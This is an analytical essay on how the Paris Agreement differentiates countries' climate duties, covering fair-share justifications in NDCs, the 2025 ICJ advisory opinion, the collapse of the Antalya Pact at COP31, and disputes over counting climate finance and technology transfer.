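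Submitting an absolute target is a weaker test of whether a country is developed than Howes makes it sound. He writes as though developed countries had to submit one, but under the final wording they only "should", so a country without one may be a developed country that ignored a recommendation. A country that does submit one may still call itself developing, as Brazil did. Bodansky is right that the lists have gone from nearly all of the agreement, but it still matters which group a country belongs to, as Howes argues. Countries now choose their own group, so a rich country that calls itself developing can keep its lighter duties for as long as it is willing to defend the label.

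Rajamani's reading fits the text better than either. She argues that negotiators replaced a single division of countries with a different form of differentiation for each subject. States choose their own emissions commitments, within expectations about progress and leadership. They get leeway on reporting according to their capacity, and the finance arrangement is close to the convention's. Ministers had already discussed this approach in Paris in July 2015, when the French and Peruvian hosts noted that differentiation would vary in practice across the elements of the agreement.

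This approach gives little weight to past emissions, as Rajamani acknowledges. Countries choose their own targets, and nothing in the agreement requires a large historical emitter to choose a higher one. Aldora, the early industrialiser that later declined, would have no extra obligation for the coal it burned. *Fairness, equity, and justice in the Paris Agreement* (2021) likewise finds that the agreement and the rulebook give most weight to capability, then vulnerability, and least to responsibility for emissions. It also finds that the parties barely specified these criteria and did not rank them.

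### Dynamic or merely weaker?

Voigt and Ferreira, who had negotiated for Norway and Brazil, see the agreement as a system in which differences between countries can change over time. The annexes recorded which countries were rich in 1992. Under Article 4.3, each government must instead ask every five years what its highest possible ambition is, given its present responsibility and capabilities. They argue that this creates a duty of care, which requires a government to act in proportion to the danger and do what it reasonably can. A country can do more as it grows richer, so the standard rises without anyone amending the annexes. Mayer, in *The ‘Highest Possible Ambition’ on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard*, agrees that the phrase can help to judge whether a state has met its duties, but only in some circumstances.

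The agreement's weak point is that it measures progress against each country's own last plan, so a government that began with an easy target can satisfy the wording by improving on it slightly every five years. If one country moves from a 10 per cent cut to 15 per cent, and a comparable one moves from 40 to 45, both have progressed equally and the gap between them remains the same. The phrase "highest possible ambition" is meant to prevent this, but each government decides what is possible when it writes its own plan.

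Before the conference, Climate Action Network's *A Different Differentiation* argued that "self-differentiation is not good enough" and called for a system that followed changing levels of development and capability. Brechin's *Top-Down to Bottom-Up* (2025) argues that the agreement diluted CBDR by replacing legal accountability with peer pressure. National plans use different base years and cover different gases and industries, so it is hard to tell whether a country is doing its share. Poor countries also have little recourse if promised support does not arrive. Brechin recommends a common structure for NDCs and stronger oversight.

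These critics are right that the agreement can enforce little, but the system they compare it with had enforced little too. By 2013, most large emitters had no binding target. *Balancing Equity and Effectiveness* (Carlarne and Colavecchio, 2019) answers the critics differently, arguing that the agreement gives countries a more open forum in which to state what they think is fair and why, and so more chances to bring climate justice into the regime. This helps a small state with a good argument, but only if larger states have to respond. Huggins similarly argues in *Shifting Traction* that procedures will protect developing countries' interests only if they come with strong accountability.

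In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave some support to the dynamic reading. It took "different national circumstances" to mean that a state's status as developed or developing is not fixed and depends on its present situation, but it did not say which states had changed status. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the court was the first international court to interpret the agreement, and it applied a stringent standard of due diligence to states' climate duties. Rajamani doubts that the opinion will have as much practical effect as its language suggests, because governments still determine their own contributions.

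## Has the Paris approach settled the dispute?

The Paris Agreement ended the argument over which countries must submit a climate plan by requiring one from every party. Each government decides what its own plan contains, and governments have since argued about whether those plans are fair. Eleven years on, they still have no agreed way to judge fairness.

### Who takes part

By 2025, every party to the climate convention except Iran, Libya and Yemen had joined the Paris Agreement, and nearly all had submitted at least one national climate plan (NDC). The United States left in January 2026, but the remaining members still produce more than four-fifths of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. That is far wider coverage than the Kyoto targets had, though a government can make its NDC as easy to meet as it likes.

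Governments have been slow to submit their latest plans, which were due in February 2025 and run to 2035, although submitting a plan is one of the few things the agreement requires of every party. Only 60 parties, which produced 63 per cent of world emissions, had submitted or announced one by 30 September 2025, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming*. About two-thirds of countries had submitted plans by the time the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its annual assessment in October 2026, according to the summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), and the rest were well over a year late.

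### How far the plans go

UNEP estimates that the world will warm by about 2.6°C by 2100 if countries carry out their latest plans in full, and by 2.8°C under present policies, as reported in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The Paris goal is to stay well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. A year earlier, in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), UNEP estimated warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C under full implementation and expected the American withdrawal to add about 0.1°C. Small changes from year to year mean little, because UNEP also revises its methods, which explained part of the improvement between its 2024 and 2025 estimates.

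UNEP now considers it impossible to keep warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. In its most ambitious remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to about 1.5°C by 2100 (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026). The table compares the cuts in the new plans with UNEP's central estimates of the cuts needed, all relative to 2025 emissions.

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
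| New NDCs, carried out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

By 2035 the plans would achieve roughly half of the cuts needed to limit warming to 2°C, and a quarter to a third of those needed for the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C.

World emissions have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, down from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015. The Paris Agreement may deserve some of the credit, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but solar and wind power also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Rich countries can point to the larger number of countries with rising emissions, and developing countries can reply that, as UNEP notes,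 emissions have yet to peak in several countries with high emissions per person and large past emissions.

Many governments need stronger policies to meet even the targets they chose. Those on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than they are already heading for, as the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) pointed out when UNEP published its assessment. A country heading for 80 million tonnes a year can promise to stay below 100 million and succeed without doing anything more. Meeting an NDC is therefore poor evidence that a country is doing its share.

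### The United States leaves again

President Trump first took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered his government to leave the climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after formal notice, so the United States cannot leave before January 2027. Until it leaves, it still has a duty as an Annex II country to help fund developing countries, even if it does not pay.

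If the United States left the convention, a later president could not rejoin the Paris Agreement as quickly as Biden did, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether returning to the convention would require another Senate vote.

American complaints about unequal duties continued after national plans replaced the lists. When Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, he objected that China could let its emissions grow for another thirteen years and that India had made its participation conditional on foreign aid. The Senate had made much the same complaint in 1997, but this time China had chosen its own date for peak emissions and the United States its own target.

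### How governments defend their plans

The Paris rulebook requires each government to explain why it considers its NDC fair and ambitious. Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues (2021), in *National ‘fair shares’ in reducing greenhouse gas emissions*, tested these explanations against the principles of international environmental law. They examined 168 NDCs submitted by the end of 2020, including 41 revised ones. They updated an existing dataset of the indicators governments had used to justify their NDCs, such as emissions per person, and recorded which NDCs mentioned legal principles, directly or by implication. For example, an NDC that mentioned a country's vulnerability without naming a principle counted as an implicit reference to "special circumstances". Finally, they checked whether each indicator had support from any of the principles relevant to sharing the effort.

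In the plans where governments explained their own share, they mentioned sustainable development most often, explicitly in 136, followed by special circumstances in 122. Although CBDR had held up the negotiations for years, only 59 plans, about a third, mentioned it explicitly, and another 18 implied it.

| Reason given for fairness | NDCs giving it | Supported by the principles? |
|---|---|---|
| Small share of world emissions | 111 | Yes for 59 from least developed countries or small islands, no for the other 52 |
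| Emissions per person | 73 | Yes |
| Status as a least developed country or small island state | 61 | Yes |
| Progress beyond the country's own earlier effort | 55 | No |
| Historical responsibility | 37 | Yes |
| Income per person | 27 | Yes |
| Consistency with the country's own targets | 26 | No |
| Emissions per unit of economic output | 24 | No |
| A year for peak emissions | 10 | No |
| Lowest-cost path | 8 | No |

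In total, the table lists 175 uses of unsupported reasons and 257 of supported ones, so about two in five justifications were unsupported. Fewer than 175 plans relied on unsupported reasons, since there were only 168 plans and many gave several reasons.

The most common reason countries give is their small share of world emissions, and it is the easiest to refute. If a hundred countries each emit 0.3 per cent of the world total, excusing each of them for being small leaves 30 per cent of emissions unaddressed. Courts have also rejected the argument. In a 2019 case over a coal mine in New South Wales, Justice Preston held that climate change results from many individually small sources and that cutting those sources will solve it.

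Other reasons fail because they do not address fairness. Emissions per unit of output, the measure in China's and India's early pledges, is a type of target and does not explain why the target is fair. The lowest-cost path shows where cuts are cheapest but not who should pay for them. Rajamani and colleagues are more sympathetic to governments that cite progress beyond their earlier efforts, because the Paris Agreement calls for it. But progress makes a plan fair only if it brings the country closer to what it owes.

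A government that fails this test has not necessarily broken the law, because several of the principles are not binding. Passing it also proves little, because the principles support using emissions per person, income or historical responsibility as an indicator, and a government can choose whichever requires the least of it. Governments also rarely used their chosen indicator to calculate a fair cut for themselves, let alone for others.

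Rajamani and colleagues made such calculations, using published studies and leaving out methods that the principles did not support. They found that, to be consistent with the Paris temperature goal, only India among the G20 members could let its emissions rise for a time above their level when the study appeared. Developed countries' emissions would have to be below zero in 2030. No rich country could plausibly achieve that at home, so each would have to pay for cuts elsewhere. Governments that would owe so much have a strong reason not to agree on a formula.

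### Why the stocktake cannot judge one country

The Paris Agreement includes a review every five years, called the global stocktake, but Article 14 limits it to "collective progress". The rulebook also excludes any focus on individual parties. At the end of the first stocktake, in Dubai in December 2023, governments called on one another to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". They did not say which countries should go first or how far each should go.

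Judging one country's pledge would require a rule for dividing the total. Suppose Aldora and Brenn, the two invented countries from the start, must together cut 100 million tonnes a year, and each has pledged 30 million. A stocktake would show a combined shortfall of 40 million tonnes.

| Rule for dividing the 100 million tonnes | Aldora owes | Brenn owes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By emissions since 1850 | 91 million | 9 million | Aldora is 61 million short, Brenn has pledged 21 million too much |
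| By total national income | 44 million | 56 million | Aldora is 14 million short, Brenn 26 million short |

Brenn has done more than its share under one rule and too little under the other. The parties have never chosen a rule, so each country can accept that the world is falling short and still argue that its own plan is fair.

Campaigners have therefore asked courts to decide whether countries are doing their fair share. The Dutch Supreme Court considered this question for the Netherlands in the 2019 Urgenda case, and claimants have since raised fair shares in other national courts and at the European Court of Human Rights. A national court can order only its own government to do more.

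### What the International Court of Justice decided

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, which the UN General Assembly had requested. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts treat them as authoritative accounts of the law. The court addressed whether past emissions should affect what a state owes now and whether a country's status as developed or developing can change, two questions that diplomats had avoided since 1992.

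The court held that CBDR takes into account, among other things, states' "historical and current contributions to cumulative GHG emissions", their present capabilities and their national circumstances. It read both the convention and the Paris Agreement as allowing for historical contributions, although Rajamani finds no compelling evidence in the treaties that their parties had ever agreed to count past emissions.

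The court was much more cautious about customary law, which also applies to states outside the climate treaties. Customary law requires states to take due care to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court held that developed states must meet a more demanding standard of care because of their capabilities, but it did not say whether large past emissions raise the standard further. Rajamani calls the omission telling. If past contributions counted under customary law, someone would have to decide whether they also counted for other kinds of pollution, or for a river that only two countries share.

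On the second question, the court held that a state's status "is not static". It placed developed states at one end of a spectrum and the least developed countries at the other. Between them it placed states, which it did not name, that had progressed considerably since 1992. Some of these now emit a great deal and can do something meaningful about it.

The court counted historical emissions, which increases what Europe and the United States owe, but it also treated a country's status as changeable, which increases what China, South Korea and the Gulf states owe. It did not say how much weight to give past emissions relative to present capability, so its opinion would not settle whether Aldora or Brenn should do more.

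Judge Xue Hanqin of China objected to the middle group. She counted 110 developing states in it, between 40 developed states and 44 least developed countries. She argued that without "specific and credible criteria" the group has no legal basis in the treaties and might look like a departure from their division of burdens. The group's size supports her complaint about vagueness, since it includes both Kenya and Singapore. But she counted every developing state that is not among the least developed, while the court was describing only states that had progressed considerably, probably a much smaller number.

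Rajamani accepts that no criteria define the middle group but replies that the treaties have never had any for the other groups either. Judge Xue's objection therefore applies equally to the old division she was defending.

Other judges thought the court had done too little with CBDR. Judge Yusuf accused it of drawing a "formalistic veil" over unequal contributions to climate change, and Judge Sebutinde thought developed countries should have additional obligations. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland, from India and the United States, put more weight on capabilities and warned in a joint declaration that differentiation was not a "get-out-of-jail card".

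Rajamani doubts the opinion's practical effect because she sees a "chasm" between the strengthened law and the bodies that would have to carry it out. The Paris Agreement has no institution that can apply the court's criteria. The court held, for instance, that states must cooperate to achieve "concrete emission reduction targets or a methodology" for working out each state's contribution. States tried such targets under the Kyoto Protocol and abandoned them, and three decades of talks about a methodology have produced little agreement. She considers the requirement unachievable within the climate treaties.

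Her argument is persuasive about the treaties, where any new formula would need consensus. The opinion could matter more in national courts, where claimants can now cite the world's highest court for the view that past emissions count. But rulings that rely on it would mainly affect governments that obey their courts, and those are not always the governments that owe the most.

### The failed pact at Antalya

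Governments had a chance to respond to the new estimates at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Turkey presided and Australia led the negotiations. The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, without agreement on its main political decision, the Antalya Pact. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the text in the final hours. The text had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. It also promoted carbon capture, according to Euronews' *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026).

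allAfrica (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama and others rejected the pact because they thought it an inadequate response to the accelerating climate crisis. Some environmental groups agreed that no pact was better than this one. Patricia Zurita of Conservation International told Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, that a weak agreement would have been worse than none, though she also said the world could not afford the delay.

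Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for the pact's collapse. On their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. It wanted the pact to include a "roadmap" for that transition, a voluntary initiative that Brazil had begun as host of the previous conference. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, the Arab Group and the African Group did not support including the roadmap, and some delegates said they could not accept any voluntary initiative in a formal decision. Many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact without it, although they thought the pact was weak on money and already favoured European priorities.

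The two accounts agree on most of what happened. The European Union insisted on language about fossil fuels, other countries refused it, and the European Union and its allies then rejected a text without it. Each side could block the other under consensus, so who caused the failure depends mostly on whether the demand was reasonable. Chatterjee and Kung, like Raman on Durban, wrote for the Third World Network and rely on unnamed sources for the private meetings. Both sides also seem to have overstated their numbers. The European Union reportedly claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap, while Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not. Those figures add up to more than 230 countries, but the convention has 198 parties.

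The split did not follow the 1992 lists. Panama, which is outside Annex I, and several vulnerable countries rejected the text, as did the European Union. Some small island states and least developed countries joined the European Union in pressing for the roadmap, while others went to the Australian negotiators to oppose it. The island states had also sided with Europe against India at Durban in 2011. Countries that export oil and gas, or depend on cheap coal, have more to lose from a commitment to stop using fossil fuels.

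The older division was still visible in the arguments about fairness. Developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance and the European Union's carbon border charge, which makes importers pay for the emissions from producing goods such as steel. One delegate called the European position hypocritical because Europe had been buying gas from Africa. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) lists equity among the widening rifts, alongside fossil fuels and money.

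Around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35 per cent by 2035, and this did not need every country's agreement. But only the full conference can change what national climate plans (NDCs) must contain, and it failed to agree on guidance about their features. Under the conference's rules, that item automatically goes on the next session's agenda.

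## Did the promised money and technology reach developing countries?

Under Article 4.7 of the climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries meet theirs on finance and technology. Article 4.3 requires the developed countries listed in Annex II to pay the full cost of developing countries' reports to the UN and the "agreed full incremental costs" of their other measures. An incremental cost is the extra cost of the cleaner choice. If a coal plant costs $100 million and a wind farm with the same output costs $130 million, the donors owe $30 million.

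Article 4.7 can mean that a developing country has no obligation to act if it receives no support, or that poor countries will do little without help. The word "will" fits the second reading better, but developing countries have mostly argued for the first. The convention does not settle the question because it doesn't specify how much support is enough or who decides whether it has arrived.

### The goal of $100 billion a year

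Developed countries made their first large climate finance pledge at Copenhagen in 2009, promising to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. They later extended the goal to 2025. They attached conditions to the money, which was to come in the context of "meaningful mitigation actions and transparency".

Developed countries met their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance two years late. The total was $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021, $115.9 billion in 2022 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Figures for 2025 will not appear before 2027. The OECD, most of whose members are donors, has tracked the goal since 2015 at the donors' request, but governments never agreed on what should count towards it.

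The OECD adds together public finance that governments provide directly, the developed countries' share of finance from development banks and climate funds, export credits, and private investment that public money helped to attract. Private investment rose by a third in 2024, while public finance fell by 2.6 per cent to $101.6 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* objects that the growth did not come from governments' own bilateral spending. That is true, although public finance alone still passed $100 billion.

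Low-income countries received only $9.6 billion in 2024, about 7 per cent of the total and less than in 2022. Adaptation accounted for a quarter of the total, down from a third in 2020. Lenders and investors prefer projects that earn an income, such as solar farms that sell electricity, over projects such as sea walls, which usually earn none.

### What a loan is worth

Loans dominate climate finance, according to *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a study for the charity Oxfam (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026). The OECD's total includes loans at face value, so a $100 million loan counts the same as a $100 million grant, even though the borrower must repay it.

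The alternative is to count only a loan's grant equivalent, the part that amounts to a gift. Suppose a government lends $100 million for 20 years at 1 per cent interest. It receives $1 million a year and gets the $100 million back at the end. Money received in the future is worth less than money today, so the lender reduces the value of each payment by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the payments are worth $59 million today, and the gift is $41 million. At 7 per cent, the payments are worth $36 million, and the gift is $64 million.

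The OECD's aid statistics use fixed discount rates of 6 to 9 per cent, depending on how poor the borrower is. Kowalzig and colleagues instead use each lender's own borrowing rate, plus a margin for the risk of default. The last column of the table applies their averages for Japan's low-interest climate loans in 2024.

| Method | The invented loan | $100 million lent by Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | $100 million | $100 million |
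| Grant equivalent, OECD's method | $64 million (at 7%) | $69.7 million |
| Grant equivalent, Oxfam's method | $41 million (at 4%) | $41.9 million |

Kowalzig and colleagues then recalculated the total. They also counted as little as 30 per cent of the money for bilateral projects in which climate was only a secondary aim, and excluded private investment and export credits.

| Source of finance, 2024 | OECD total, $ billion | Oxfam's estimate, $ billion |
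|---|---|---|
| Bilateral public finance | 43.9 | 18.9–28.0 |
| Development banks | 50.5 | 9.9–11.3 |
| Climate funds and other multilateral bodies | 7.2 | 4.0–5.4 |
| Export credits | 4.6 | 0 |
| Private investment | 30.6 | 0 |
| Total | 136.7 | 32.7–44.7 |

By this count, developed countries never came near $100 billion. The choice of discount rate explains little of the gap, since Kowalzig and colleagues still get only $36.6 billion to $49.3 billion when they use the OECD's fixed rates. About a third of the gap comes from leaving out private investment and export credits, and most of the rest comes from counting development bank loans at less than their face value.

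Oxfam's method measures what the money cost the giver, which can be less than the receiver gained. Oxfam estimates that the World Bank's main lending arm made a small profit on its ordinary climate loans in 2024, so they cost it nothing. But a government that would pay 10 per cent interest on the bond market gains a good deal by borrowing from the bank at 6 per cent. Kowalzig and colleagues do not accuse the OECD of miscounting, and they describe their own figures as an approximation of donors' effort. Their figures are still more relevant to the convention, because Article 4.3 promises to cover extra costs, and a country that repays a loan in full with interest has covered those costs itself.

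### The goal of $300 billion

At the 2024 conference in Baku, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They did not specify what share of this developed countries must provide. They also called on everyone, including private investors, to raise total funding for developing countries to $1.3 trillion a year.

The new goal also counts all of the development banks' climate finance. Under the old goal, the OECD left out the share attributed to developing countries, which own part of the banks. OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* puts that share at $20.8 billion of the banks' $71.3 billion in 2024. Including it raises the 2024 total to $157.5 billion, more than half the new target, with no additional finance.

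### Should China and the Gulf states pay?

The Paris Agreement does not define donors or recipients, so the OECD based its lists of each on the old annexes. Its donors are the members of Annex II, every member of the European Union, Liechtenstein and Monaco. Bulgaria is therefore a donor, China, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore count as developing countries, and Russia is in neither group.

Western governments want China and the richer Gulf states to contribute to climate finance, citing those countries' wealth and current emissions and the West's shrinking share of the world economy. The G77 and China respond by citing Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, which obliges only developed countries to pay. Raman (2026), in *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1*, reports that at COP31 the bloc again called this a legal obligation that continues the one in Article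 4.3 of the UN climate convention. China, unlike Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, also has a fairness argument, because its average income is still far below that of most donors.

China already provides climate money to other developing countries. In November 2024 its vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, said it had provided and mobilised more than 177 billion yuan (about $24.5 billion) for their climate projects since 2016. That is roughly $3 billion a year, close to the yearly average Britain promised for the five years to 2026. The World Resources Institute estimates a higher figure, about $45 billion between 2013 and 2022, or $4.5 billion a year. China has not published a full list of projects or its method, so it is unclear how much of its figure is loans or what their grant equivalent would be. The United Arab Emirates has also given money, including $100 million in 2023 to the UN fund for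 countries that suffer climate damage.

China calls its money South-South cooperation and treats it as separate from developed countries' duty to provide finance under Article 9.1. Counting it would add only about 3 per cent to the OECD's total, so the argument is mostly about precedent. If China accepted the label of donor, it would find it harder to refuse a share of the next goal or to claim a developing country's treatment elsewhere in the regime. Developed countries have a similar reason to want China to accept the label, because each new donor makes the old division seem less binding. The Baku decision left the question open, and Kowalzig and colleagues find it unclear whether voluntary finance between developing countries will count towards the $300 billion or come on top of it.

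### Finance at COP31

The same dispute took up much of the finance negotiations at Antalya in November 2026. Developing countries wanted a new work programme on climate finance to cover only Article 9.1. Developed countries wanted it to cover all of Article 9, and Switzerland proposed a separate strand on bringing in new contributors. At one point Switzerland, New Zealand and the European Union suggested having no text.

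The parties agreed to discuss delivery of finance, "including through Article 9.1", at their 2027 and 2028 conferences. This was a small win for developing countries. They kept the subject on the agenda, but the decision sets no amounts and requires the talks to be "non-prescriptive". Palmuu (2026) calls it a big win in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, written for the Third World Network, which supports developing countries' position.

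They had less success on adaptation. In 2025, governments had called for a tripling of adaptation finance by 2035 without saying what they would triple, and the choice of baseline makes a large difference:

- Three times the 2019 level, about $20 billion, would be $60 billion.
- Three times the 2024 level, $34.7 billion, would be $104 billion.
- Three times the level promised for 2025, about $40 billion, would be $120 billion.

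Carbon Brief reports that developing countries proposed $120 billion and that the conference ended without a decision on it. Hong (2026) reports in *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* that the G77 and China had complained that nobody can plan against a goal with no baseline or trajectory. Developed countries had again preferred to have no text. Oxfam estimates in *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* that even tripling adaptation finance would meet only a third of poorer countries' adaptation needs.

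Donors were meanwhile promising less. Most of their multi-year pledges ran out in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, added up old and new pledges from a tracker kept by two environmental groups. The old pledges came to about $42 billion a year in public money, and the new ones, which cover the rest of the decade, come to less than $12 billion a year. Only five countries had made new pledges, and Britain was the only large donor among them. Germany, France and Japan had announced none, and nobody expects any from the United States.

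Spending will probably not fall by 70 per cent, because pledges only state what donors intend to spend. Germany will go on funding some climate projects whether or not it announces a total. But pledges have been a fair guide to spending in the past, since the $42 billion pledged was close to the $43.9 billion that governments provided directly in 2024. Recipients also need to know how much money to expect, because a country cannot plan a ten-year irrigation scheme around funding that donors announce one budget at a time. An early draft of the failed Antalya Pact, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), welcomed the fact that donors had passed the old goal "by a growing margin".

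### What the Technology Mechanism does

The convention promised technology as well as money. In 2010 the parties set up the Technology Mechanism, which has two parts. The Technology Executive Committee, a group of experts, gives policy advice. The Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN), which the UN Environment Programme runs from Copenhagen, helps individual countries.

A government that wants help sends the centre a request through a national office. A town might need a flood warning system, or a ministry might want efficiency standards for refrigerators. The centre's staff draw up a plan and hire a firm, university or research institute from its network to do the work, at no charge to the country. The result is usually a study, a draft policy, training or a small pilot project, and the centre does not buy power stations or license patents.

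UNEP's *Proposal to Host the Climate Technology Centre* (2026) reports that the centre has served 115 developing countries and has 985 organisations in its network. It typically handles about 130 requests a year and completes about 30. Each project can cost up to about $250,000, so 30 projects provide at most about $7.5 million of help. The centre's budget has been roughly $10 million a year. The OECD's climate finance total for 2024 was more than ten thousand times that budget.

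The projects' benefits are hard to judge because UNEP was bidding to keep its role as host and most of its figures are counts of activities. UNEP credits the centre with helping countries win further funding but gives no total, and it admits that hiring and procurement needed to be faster. By the end of 2025, the mechanism's two parts had issued none of the five sets of joint policy recommendations they aimed to complete by 2027, and neither of two planned joint publications, according to CTCN's *Monitoring and evaluation report on the implementation of joint activities* (2026).

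The parties struggled to agree on who should pay for even this small centre. One option in a UNFCCC draft invited contributions from "Parties in a position to do so", and the other addressed only developed countries. The first wording would have let donors ask China for money, which was also the issue in the finance dispute. The parties did agree on a host for the centre at COP31. Chatterjee and Kung rank that as the most significant of seven decisions on technology.

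### The dispute over patents

Many developing countries had wanted rights as well as advice. In the talks before Copenhagen, some proposed wider use of compulsory licences, by which a government lets local firms use a patented invention without the owner's consent, in return for a fee. Bolivia wanted to exclude climate technologies from patents altogether in developing countries. The United States, Japan and others replied that weaker patents would discourage invention and make companies less willing to share what they knew. Neither side gave way, and the Paris Agreement does not mention patents. (The ozone treaty's fund, by contrast, can pay for patents and royalties.)

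Patents mattered less for solar and wind power than either side had assumed. John Barton, an American law professor, studied the solar, wind and biofuel industries in 2007 and found that patents were not a serious barrier in most cases. The basic inventions were old, and competition among many firms kept licence fees low.

Batteries are better evidence that patents slow the spread of technology. Lithium iron phosphate cells, a cheap type that China now makes in huge numbers, came out of university research in the United States in the 1990s. By most accounts, Chinese firms could make them without paying patent fees as long as they sold them in China. Exports grew quickly after the main patents expired around 2022, though lower costs and better designs also helped. The patents seem to have delayed the spread of these batteries outside China without stopping Chinese firms from learning to make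 them.

### How solar panels spread

American engineers made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for decades panels were too expensive for most uses. From 2000, Germany paid generous fixed prices for solar electricity, which created a large market for panels. Chinese firms entered it by buying complete production lines from European and American equipment makers and hiring managers and engineers who had trained abroad. In a 2011 study, de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière identified these as the two main ways Chinese firms acquired the technology. Cheap state credit helped the factories expand, and the price of panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. China now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and about three-quarters of its batteries.

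The Technology Mechanism played almost no part in this, since most of the learning took place before it opened. The climate treaties did help indirectly. Germany's Kyoto target reinforced the climate policy that included its subsidies, and the Clean Development Mechanism paid for some early wind farms in China and India. But German companies sold production lines to Chinese ones because it was profitable, and no treaty required them to.

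Solar panels are now reaching poorer countries in the same way. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember, equal to more than a third of the capacity of all its power stations. At that year's prices they cost around $2 billion. Families, farmers and factory owners bought most of them because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable, and little of the money was climate finance. Worldwide, renewables made up more than 85 per cent of the generating capacity added in 2025, according to *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026).

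Nobody has measured exactly how much clean technology reached developing countries through the treaties and how much through trade, but for equipment, trade was almost certainly the larger channel. China's exports of solar panels, batteries and electric cars were worth about $150 billion in 2023. Much of that went to Europe and other rich markets, but even a third of the total would exceed Oxfam's estimate of all climate aid from developed countries that year.

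This trade did not fulfil the convention's promise, however, because Pakistanis paid for their own panels, and Article 4.3 was supposed to spare developing countries the extra cost. Importing panels also does not give a country the knowledge to make them. China acquired designs, machines and know-how because it had a large industry and cheap credit to build on, and few other developing countries have both. Most now depend on imported equipment instead of imported fuel, which is still an improvement, since a panel works for 25 years even if the seller stops delivering.

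Cheap equipment also does not guarantee lower emissions. Vietnam opened its first offshore wind farm in 2013 and had nearly 70 wind farms by 2025, but its electricity use had grown twelvefold since 2000. Wind supplied almost 5 per cent of its power and coal nearly half (Thwaites, 2026, *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*).

Falling renewable energy prices have changed what developing countries stand to gain from the original bargain. Stiell says more than 90 per cent of new renewable projects produce cheaper electricity than fossil fuels. Where a solar farm costs less than a coal plant, it has no incremental cost, and a donor could argue that Article 4.3 requires no payment. But nearly all the cost of solar power comes at the start, so whether a country can afford it depends largely on the interest rate. Repaying $1 million over 20 years takes about $80,000 a year at 5 per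 cent interest and $160,000 at 15 per cent, a rate that borrowers in some poor countries face. A low-interest loan can help these borrowers more than cheaper panels. Adaptation projects such as sea walls still depend on public money because few private investors will pay for them.

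## How have other treaties set different duties for different states?

Climate negotiators first used fixed lists of countries, then let each country set its own duties. Negotiators of treaties on ozone, trade, nuclear weapons and pandemics made different choices about who sorts states into groups, what criteria they use, how long the groupings last and what support states receive.

| Agreement | Who sorts states | Test | How long the difference lasts | Support |
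|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The parties together | Developing country using little of the chemicals per person | A set number of years for each chemical, at first ten | A fund pays agreed extra costs |
| World Trade Organization agreements, 1994 | Each state, for itself | None | Varies by rule, sometimes indefinite | Mostly advice and training |
| Trade Facilitation Agreement, 2013 | Each developing state, measure by measure | Its own view of its capacity | Until a date it proposes | Some duties wait for assistance |
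| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The treaty text | Nuclear explosion before 1967 | No end date | Access to peaceful nuclear technology |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Nobody | None | Not applicable | A share of vaccines and other products |

### Ozone: more time, and a fund

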